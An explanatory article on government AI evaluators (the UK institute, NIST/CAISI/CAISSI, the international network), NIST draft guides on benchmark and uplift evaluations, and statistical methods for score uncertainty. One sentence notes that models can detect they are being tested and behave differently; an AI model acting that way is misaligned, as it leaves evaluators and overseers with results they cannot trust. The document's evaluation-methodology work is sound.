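# The role of AI Safety Institutes and NIST in setting shared standards for rigorous AI evaluation

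## Government AI evaluators and the meaning of a rigorous evaluation

AI Safety Institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to test them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed. Several institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Commerce Department that does not regulate AI. The institutes have written guidance on running AI evaluations and reporting the results, and nearly all of it is voluntary.

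In a model evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a series of tasks and scores its performance. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Others involve human participants. An uplift study, for example, is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to AI. The purpose of an evaluation may be commercial, as when a bank compares two chatbots, or public safety, as when a government tests whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

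Most people who rely on AI evaluations did none of the testing. The developer of a model usually tests it first, and companies that plan to use it, or independent testers, may do so later. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presented a draft guide in January 2026, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Governments also use them as an early warning of dangerous abilities. But the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the top AI companies, where no outsider could verify the results. It added that developers' safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency".

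### What separates a good test from a bad one

A benchmark from October 2026 can illustrate four terms that recur throughout the official guidance. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed the benchmark, DualChem, with the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67%.

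A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. A score of 67% measures only answers to questions. A model might name the right reagent but be little use to a novice who cannot run the reaction, or it might fail hard questions but still teach a beginner well. The score is therefore decent evidence that a model knows a lot of sensitive chemistry, but weaker evidence that it would make a beginner dangerous, which an uplift study would test. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), a group of government testers. It recommends the usual remedy, which is to define the ability precisely before choosing the test. A precise definition also limits what anyone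 can later claim from the score.

A result has external validity if it holds under conditions outside the test. Benchmark questions are typically self-contained, but a person with a real project asks follow-up questions, describes what went wrong and comes back the next day. A model may do better or worse in that setting than its score suggests. AI testing also has a difficulty that most other testing lacks, because models sometimes pick up cues that they are being tested and can behave differently when they do.

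An evaluation is reproducible if another team with the same information would get the same result, allowing for the variation expected from systems that do not always give the same answer. That team needs the questions, the prompts, the settings, the exact version of the model and the scoring rule. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private because, according to its policy head, Max Fenkell, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they score well on questions they have already seen. This secrecy protects construct validity but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. An evaluator can reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by publishing everything except the questions.

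Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions but refuses to give 30 of those answers because they look dangerous, so it scores 50. That score may be right for estimating what an ordinary customer would get, but it is too low for estimating what a determined criminal could extract. To estimate the latter, the evaluator should rework the prompts or test a version without the safeguards. However, an evaluator who refines the prompts on the same questions used for the final score will overstate what the model can do.

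None of this is visible in the score. A reader who sees "67%" cannot tell whether the model refused some questions, how many attempts it had, or whether its developer had trained it on similar material. For the purposes of shared standards, a rigorous evaluation has to be sound on these four points and come with a report that lets outsiders check that it is.

### Where the institutes came from

NIST was evaluating AI decades before AI safety institutes existed. It began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, and by the time of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) it had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, in fields such as speech recognition and face recognition. Most of these tests measured accuracy and how well it held up when conditions changed. Construct validity was less of a concern then because a fingerprint matcher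 has a single task that can be tested directly, whereas a language model does not. Even in 2021, NIST's planners did not believe that one meaningful metric or method could cover all of AI. The older tradition continues alongside the newer one. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a program that grades models on data exclusive to it.

The institutes date from the first global AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023. The British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, set up earlier that year, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Its founders said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American plan the same week in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S.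 Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). NIST would lead the new body, which would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI a few days before.

A year later, on November 21, 2024, institutes and similar offices met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network has since agreed on general principles for evaluations and published the guide to automated tests mentioned above.

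### New names and narrower mandates

Britain renamed its institute first, on February 14, 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and gained a new team on criminal misuse. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the same announcement, which ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination under one of its four priorities, so the stated mandate shrank.

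The American change, in June 2025, was more openly hostile to the old mission. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained that "censorship and regulations" had advanced "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and argue abroad against regulation that the administration considered burdensome. But it stayed at NIST and kept the task of writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

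On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and not to "acknowledge" the old terms (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate hardly changed, since the six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In practice, the change affects readers looking for American guidance, because newer documents use the new term in their titles (a draft on uplift studies, open for comment until February 2027, concerns "SI-Driven Uplift") and older ones do not. In December 2026,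 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI".

The Network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The second American change came in mid-2026, when NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reported that the consortium's new goals include AI innovation and adoption, though its six task groups work on measurement and evaluation.

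These changes affected what the institutes test more than how they test. A government that loses interest in bias will commission fewer tests of it, but the requirements for a sound test are the same whether the subject is discrimination or nerve agents. This may be why the work on methods has continued each time an institute was renamed.

### Five kinds of document

Much of the confusion about AI evaluation "standards" arises because people use the word for documents with very different force.

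A guideline is advice from a government agency or institute that nobody has to follow. NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, is a guideline, and the agency seeks its "voluntary adoption".

Consensus standards come from standards organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Committees of experts from industry, government and research negotiate the text until they broadly agree. These standards are voluntary, but a customer can require one in a contract, and a supplier that doesn't meet it may lose the sale. NIST takes part in this work but doesn't control it. In 2025, for instance, it published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to fit with the standards of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

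A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies can choose to sign. The most relevant one here is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which explains how a company can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its safety and security chapter. A company may legally decline to sign, but it must then show in some other way that it meets those duties. Signing is easier. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance, which gives companies a reason to follow the code that they lack for a NIST guideline.

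A law binds everyone within its scope, whether they agreed to it or not. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

A reporting template is a fixed list of fields to fill in for every report. Anyone can write one, but companies have to complete it only if it is part of a law, not if it is part of a guideline. The EU code includes a template called the Model Documentation Form, which the law firm Sidley explains lets developers record the information required by the Act's transparency duty. A template makes omissions easy to see because they leave a field empty. In a report with no set structure, readers have to know the subject well to notice that something is missing.

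### How binding and how specific

"Voluntary" sounds loose and "mandatory" sounds exact, so people tend to assume that a binding rule is also a detailed one. These are separate matters. How binding a rule is depends on what happens to a company that ignores it. How specific it is depends on whether two strangers, given the rule and an evaluation report, would agree on whether the report complies. The Network and the AI Act each supply a general rule and a specific one:

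| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | The Network's principle that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable | The Network's advice to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and the prompt templates |
| **Binding** | The AI Act's duty to evaluate the most powerful models with methods that reflect the state of the art | The AI Act's duty to document a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets |

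Rules can be more or less binding, and the EU code falls somewhere in the middle, but even a fully binding rule can leave the method of evaluation open. Two companies could both meet the Act's general duty to evaluate, one by reporting a model's average score over ten attempts and the other by reporting its best score, and their results would not be comparable. Following the Network's list of things to record would reveal the difference, but the list is voluntary. The parameter count requirement shows that lawmakers can write a rule that is both binding and specific when they want a particular fact, although the number of parameters reveals little about what a model can do.

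There are good reasons to keep rules about how to test AI general. NIST's planners were right that AI is varied, and a law that fixed the method for chemistry questions would fit a week-long software task badly and might be out of date within a year. These reasons apply much less to rules about what to report, since a template can require every evaluator to state the number of attempts per question without setting that number. Members of the Network discussed templates with AI companies in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that they recognized templates as useful but could not agree on how flexible one should be.

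## NIST's draft guides to benchmark tests and human uplift studies

NIST's main guidance on benchmark tests is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft on January 30, 2026. It covers tests that software can run and grade without a person reading every answer. The tests apply to language models and to agents, which are systems that let a model take actions such as searching a database or filling in a form.

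CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman had already written in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid. One of their examples is a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning that rests only on its accuracy at answering math problems.

The draft divides an evaluation into three stages: defining an objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI, whether they develop models, deploy them or test them for others.

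In a hypothetical case that illustrates the first two stages, a state agency is choosing between two models, Model A and Model B, to answer residents' questions about food and unemployment benefits on its website. Real agencies face similar choices. NIST has announced an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

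### Deciding what to measure

NIST wants evaluators to start with a clear objective. The agency's likely first question, which model is better, is too vague. A usable objective might be to measure how often each model gives a correct and complete answer to the eligibility questions residents actually ask, under current rules and with no caseworker checking the answer.

Each part of that sentence changes the test. "Under the rules now in force" means that a model that gives last year's income limit is wrong, even if the limit was right when its developer trained it. "When no caseworker checks the answer" means that the model must be more accurate. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but inadequate for working alone. On the agency's website, that accuracy would mean one resident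 in ten got a wrong answer that nobody caught.

The agency also has to decide whether it cares more about typical performance or the worst mistakes. According to the draft, "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", and measuring worst cases is an emerging practice. The two measures can favor different models. Suppose the website receives 50,000 questions a month. Model A gets 4% of them wrong, or 2,000, but nearly all its mistakes concern office hours and addresses. Model B gets only 3% wrong, or 1,500, but 500 of those mistakes tell eligible people that they do not qualify. Model B is more accurate on average, but Model A is the safer choice because its mistakes are less serious.

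NIST acknowledges that automated benchmark tests cannot meet every evaluation objective and recommends them particularly where time, expertise or money is short. An agency can use a benchmark to grade answers against a key, but not to learn whether a resident who reads a correct answer will understand it and send in the right form. The agency needs to watch people use its website to find that out.

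### Choosing the questions

Once the agency has an objective, it can look for a benchmark that meets it. A public benchmark of legal or administrative questions would take little work to use, and other organizations may already have published scores on it. But it would be a proxy, since skill at general legal questions only suggests skill at this state's benefit rules. To measure that skill directly, the agency could collect perhaps 200 real questions from its own records, remove the personal details and have experienced caseworkers write the answers. This takes more work, and the scores will be of little use to anyone outside the state.

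The draft's advice on selecting benchmarks also covers contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. Suppose the agency picks a public benchmark of 200 questions, and 60 of them were in Model A's training data. Model A gets 58 of those 60 right and 98 of the other 140, for 156 in total, or 78%. None of the questions were in Model B's training data, and it gets 150 right, or 75%. Model A appears to be ahead, but it scored only 70% on the questions that were not in its training data, and residents will send new questions. The agency usually cannot check a developer's training data, so it has a strong reason to write its own questions and keep them private.

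Even if the questions are private, the answer key can be wrong, because caseworkers disagree about hard cases and benefit rules can change within months. The agency should date its key and have a second caseworker check it before giving the questions to any model.

### Designing the protocol

The second stage begins with the protocol, which sets how to put the questions to the models and score the answers. The draft gives four principles for the protocol, which conflict with one another: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization.

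For comparability, the agency would give both models the same instructions and rulebook, so that any difference in scores comes from the models. For external validity, it would copy the conditions of the live website, including the search tool that finds the relevant rule. Performance optimization, a form of elicitation, means adjusting the set-up until a model does its best. This can conflict with comparability, because the instructions that suit Model A may not suit Model B. If the agency uses one set of instructions for both, it may be measuring which model they suit better. If it writes separate instructions, it has to consider whether it put equal effort into each. A reasonable compromise is to spend the same number of hours tuning the set-up for each model, using practice questions that do not appear in the final test.

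The time needed to grade answers limits how much the agency can test. If it asks two models 200 questions in three different wordings, five times each, it will have 6,000 answers. A caseworker who spent two minutes grading each one would need 200 hours. For this reason, automated evaluations often use another language model as the grader, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes. The agency can check that model's grading by having caseworkers grade a few hundred of the same answers and comparing the results.

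The test includes different wordings because models are sensitive to phrasing. A caseworker would write "Does part-time employment affect eligibility?", while a resident might write "do i lose my food money if i work weekends". The draft discusses this problem and describes sensitivity analyses, in which the evaluator changes one feature of the test and measures how much the score changes. If Model A scores 85% on the caseworkers' wording and 70% on the residents', comparing the two scores shows the agency how much wording affects the model's accuracy, which neither score would show alone.

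The draft also emphasizes documenting the protocol's settings, including the number of attempts at each question. Without this record, the agency could not repeat the test on a new model next year and compare the results.

### Running the test and finding the bugs

The remaining steps are to write the code, run it, track the results and look for errors. The draft rightly treats debugging as a separate practice, because a faulty evaluation usually produces a plausible number rather than crashing. If a mistake in the agency's code leaves the rulebook out of the prompt, both models will answer from memory and score perhaps 50%, and the agency may conclude that the technology isn't ready. If the grading script accepts only the word "yes", it will mark down a correct answer such as "Yes, if you earn less than the limit".

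The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organization, tried the draft's approach on models that recommend houses to buyers. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that the automated scoring missed made-up content and failures in the prompt template, which people found by reading the raw data. The organization also warned that the whole evaluation stops working if the company behind the judge model withdraws it. Replacing the judge would mean regrading some old answers to find out whether a change in scores came from the new judge or from the model under test.

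Errors in the benchmark itself can be just as misleading. The Princeton researchers found grading mistakes in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests. An agent that confidently solved a task looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answer keys, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

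### Suggestions, and a draft without a final version

NIST worded important parts of this advice as suggestions. For example, it says evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", so an evaluator who considers this and decides against it has still followed the guide. NIST also marks some practices, such as releasing transcripts, as emerging, and asked commenters which of its practices were established. These choices fit a young field, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a given evaluation complies.

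This matters more as evaluation results reach more readers. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons points out that these results increasingly feed into credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. An insurer deciding whether to cover the benefits agency would want to know whether the test was done properly, and could learn little about that from a statement that the agency considered the recommended practices.

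The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have finished the guide. In early December 2026, the center's news list showed no final version. When the Network published its own guide in July, it linked to the January draft. A final version may well have a different number, because NIST has begun to issue its "Super Intelligence" documents in a series called SP 2400. In November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems as SP 2400-102; the previous edition was NIST AI 100-2.

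### What the commenters asked for

The Princeton researchers' main objection is that the draft concentrates on capability and covers reliability too little. An example shows why they think accuracy is not enough. Suppose Models A and B each answer 70% of the agency's 200 questions correctly. Model A always fails the same 60 questions, all about income from self-employment, while Model B has a 30% chance of failing any question on each attempt. A single run of the test gives both models about 70%. After five runs, Model A has answered 140 questions correctly every time, but Model B has done so for only about 34 (200 × 0.7⁵). The agency could send self-employment questions to its staff and let Model A handle the rest, but it could not do the same with Model B, whose failures are spread randomly across all the questions.

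The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or how well it copes with changed wording, altered data and technical faults;
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how much harm its failures do.

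Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Princeton University calls these findings preliminary, and the study used few benchmarks. It does not cover models released in 2026, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed. The argument for measuring reliability separately does not depend on the size of that gap.

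The January draft already contains some of what the researchers want. It mentions robustness, discusses prompt sensitivity, and lists the number of attempts per question among the settings an evaluator should choose. But it treats repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the researchers want them to be a basic requirement. It also doesn't cover asking a model how confident it is and comparing its answer with the outcome. The researchers are right to want repeated attempts for agents that act alone. But an evaluator who only wants to compare two averages on a fixed budget will usually learn more from adding questions than from repeating them. NIST could accommodate both cases by tying the number of attempts to the evaluation's objective.

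The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups objected that the most consequential decisions come in the first stage, when the evaluator chooses what to measure, and that a well-run test can still miss the worst harms. The alliance had examined whether models steered homebuyers to different neighborhoods based on race. It found that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect this.

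The benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. If Model A answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 70% in Spanish, and 85% of the questions are in English, its overall score is 87%. If the agency looked only at that score, it would miss that Spanish speakers get wrong answers three times as often as English speakers. Civil rights lawyers would call this a possible disparate impact, meaning that a system applies the same rule to everyone but produces worse outcomes for a protected group. This is distinct from disparate treatment, which would occur if the model gave different answers to identical questions because of a resident's race or national origin. An evaluator can find disparate impact by comparing scores across groups, and disparate treatment by changing only the detail that identifies the group and asking again.

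The coalition asked NIST to include both checks in its advice on objectives for high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and employment. It also wanted evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect such disparities, involve legal and compliance staff, and keep monitoring a system after its release. NFHA phrased several of these requests as requirements, which a voluntary guideline cannot impose. The requests also conflict with the center's mandate, which has been narrower since 2025. The draft already tells evaluators to define their objective, so NIST could easily make the more modest change of asking them to state which groups of users the result must hold for. Under the current text, the agency may test its Spanish answers, but the advice on objectives doesn't prompt it to do so.

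NIST has not publicly responded to either group. It said it did not plan to publish the feedback, and outsiders cannot tell which suggestions it accepted until it releases a revised text.

### From testing models to testing people

If the agency decided to give Model A to its caseworkers instead of the public, it would want to know whether caseworkers with the model decide more cases correctly than caseworkers without it. A benchmark would not measure this. A model that scores 87% can make no difference if the staff already know the answers it gets right, and it can do harm if they trust the answers it gets wrong.

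Answering this takes an uplift study, and NIST now has a draft guide for those too. When NIST published AI 800-2, it said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. On November 24, 2026, it released NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments until February 22, 2027. Like AI 800-2, the guide is an initial public draft, and its advice may change.

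RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) addressed the same problem more than a year and a half earlier. "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI, the term in European law. RAND, a policy research organization, covered uplift studies and benchmarks in a single document, while NIST has given each its own guide. RAND also divided the work differently, into design, implementation, execution and documentation. A larger difference is that NIST wrote AI 800-2 chiefly for the people who run tests, while RAND also wrote for policymakers who have to judge whether somebody else's test was rigorous and for companies with evaluation duties under the EU's AI Act.

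RAND's suggestions aim at reproducibility, external validity and internal validity. A study has internal validity if the thing under study, here access to AI, caused the difference between the groups. The usual way to achieve this is a randomized controlled trial. The agency would assign caseworkers by lottery to work with or without the model, give everyone the same case files and compare the results. Because the lottery alone decides who gets the model, the two groups should differ in other respects only by chance.

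The choice of control group determines what the study measures. Caseworkers without the model should keep the manual and search engine they use now. If the agency took those away, it would credit the model with help that the manual already provides. But many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a control group with ordinary internet access may be using AI too, and the study would then underestimate the model's effect.

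The choice of participants determines how widely the result applies. New staff may gain a lot from a model that doesn't help someone with twenty years' experience, so a study of trainees would be a poor guide to the whole office. The choice of outcome needs equal care, because correct decisions, speed and job satisfaction can change in different directions. An agency that measures all three and then reports only the best one will nearly always find a benefit. The standard protection is to name one primary outcome in advance and publish the plan.

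Sample size is where many uplift studies are likely to struggle, because people are expensive. Suppose each caseworker either passes or fails a test made up of case files. Let p₁ be the share who pass without the model and p₂ the share who pass with it. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The agency needs about 59 caseworkers in each group if the model raises the pass rate from 70% to 90%, but about 290 in each group if it raises the rate only to 80%. Halving the effect here requires roughly five times as many caseworkers, and few state agencies could spare the total of 580.

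### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

CAISI's researchers listed as an open question whether AI can help people with physical tasks such as realistic laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question with a randomized trial of 153 people who had little laboratory experience, run from June to August 2025. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

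The main outcome was completion of the whole workflow. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

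*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful way to assess such a trial. It starts from an older social science framework that covers four kinds of validity: internal, external, construct and statistical. It adds a fifth principle, on transparency and whether others can repeat and verify the work.

The biology trial has strong internal validity because of its lottery, blinding and published plan. It also has better construct validity than written biology questions would, because participants had to do the work with their hands. Its main outcome is statistically weak, since the percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. By the formula above, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%, and this one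 had fewer than 80. Its headline result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference to completion. The results for individual tasks are more informative and suggest a modest benefit.

External validity is a harder problem because the trial tested models available in mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Its result is therefore not grounds for reassurance about the newer models. A laboratory trial that takes months also cannot keep up with companies that release new models every few weeks.

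In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies and recorded emerging solutions, including standardized task libraries and evaluation infrastructure with version numbers. A shared set of tasks would let another team give the same work to new novices with a 2026 model, and a precise record of the earlier set-up would help them judge whether a better result came from the model or from a change in the experiment. Neither solution would make a trial faster to run.

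## How NIST and the UK institute measure uncertainty in scores

A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might get 81 or 85 if it took the same test again, and its score could change more on 100 new questions of the same kind. About three weeks after releasing its draft guide to benchmark tests, NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a technical report on how to calculate this uncertainty. In that report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) write that some common ways of computing benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty or depend on assumptions evaluators do not know they are making.

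### Two kinds of accuracy

The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider class of questions that the benchmark represents.

The benefits agency in the earlier example wants generalized accuracy, because its 200 questions come from old records and matter only as a guide to what residents will ask next. Benchmark accuracy suits rarer cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose full list of questions is public, so learners need to know only those questions.

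A model's score is usually about the same whether it estimates benchmark accuracy, which covers a fixed list of questions, or generalized accuracy, which covers a wider class of questions, but the uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, while the uncertainty in generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

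Two variances describe these sources of chance. The variance between items, σ_b², measures how much a model's success rate differs from question to question. The variance within items, σ_w², measures how inconsistently it answers the same question. If a test has n questions and the model attempts each one K times, the standard errors are

SE for these questions = √(σ_w² / nK)

SE for the wider class = √((σ_b² + σ_w² / K) / n)

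A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If calculated correctly, about 95 out of 100 such intervals will contain the true value.

### A score of 83 out of 100

For a score p on n questions with one attempt each, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

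With p = 0.83 and n = 100, the confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. If a regulator required 80%, the model's measured score would be high enough, but the evidence would not show that its true score is at least 80%.

Most evaluators who report an interval use the simpler p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the scores of large samples following a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked this formula on simulated tests where the true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, intervals labeled 95% contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The formula also fails for scores at or near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 receives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

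Now suppose the evaluator repeats the test and finds that the variance between items is 0.10 and the variance within items is 0.041. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| | One trial per question | Ten trials per question |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 questions | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| The wider class of questions | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Ten trials per question cut the uncertainty about these 100 questions by more than two-thirds but barely reduce the uncertainty about the wider class. Even a thousand trials per question would not bring the standard error for the wider class below 3.2 points, because the evaluator would still have only 100 questions. Using the same 1,000 answers on 1,000 different questions would lower it to 1.2 points. However, someone would have to write 900 more questions, which for specialized subjects usually costs more than running the model.

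The evaluator needs some repeated runs to estimate the two variances. With a single run, the evaluator can't tell whether a question the model got wrong is one it always fails or one it usually passes. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a 2026 paper on benchmarks that language models grade, makes this point about single-run designs and uses three runs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing the inconsistency by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. At zero temperature, a model that used to choose the right answer 60% of the time on a true-or-false question always gets it right, and one that chose it 40% of the time always gets it wrong. The variance within items disappears, but the variance between items grows, tripling in Miller's example, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

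### The mixed model

The formulas above use nothing more than averages. Keller and colleagues compare them with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. The standard form for answers that are either right or wrong is

y_ijk ~ Bernoulli(p_ij)

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_i − d_j

d_j ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here y_ijk is 1 if AI model i answers question j correctly on attempt k, and 0 otherwise. "Bernoulli" means each attempt is like the toss of a weighted coin, and p_ij is the chance of success. AI model i has ability a_i, and question j has difficulty d_j. In the last line, difficulties are modeled as draws from a bell curve centered on zero, and τ² measures their spread.

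The left side of the second line is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps predicted chances between 0 and 1. Equal steps in ability multiply the odds by the same factor. CAISI used a related method, inspired by the item response theory behind many school exams, when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task, which would raise a model's chance of success from 50% to 75%, or from 75% to 90%.

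The statistical model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, here the abilities of particular AI models, with random effects, here the difficulties of questions that represent a larger class. The evaluator decides which effects are fixed and which are random, and this choice determines how far the result generalizes. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), several language models answered the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. The study treated the questions as fixed and the papers as random, so its conclusions extend to other papers but not to other questions.

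An evaluator cannot calculate generalized accuracy from the ability figure alone. If a_i is 2 and τ is 2, the AI model has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. Its accuracy averaged over all difficulties is only about 78%, because hard questions lower its chances more than easy ones raise them.

### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. The models were tested on three well-known benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test).

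The methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave the widest intervals. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. Averaging several trials per question narrowed the intervals, and the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals much wider than necessary because it includes variation from question selection, which does not matter when the set of questions is fixed. NIST says that GLMMs are more precise "in many cases", but the added precision depends on further assumptions.

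The GLMM also estimates how hard each benchmark question is. Its estimates showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The estimates had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels, perhaps because people and language models find different questions hard, or because the labels are wrong even for people. Evaluators can also use the estimates to look for faulty questions. If strong models all fail a question that seems easy, a person should check the answer key.

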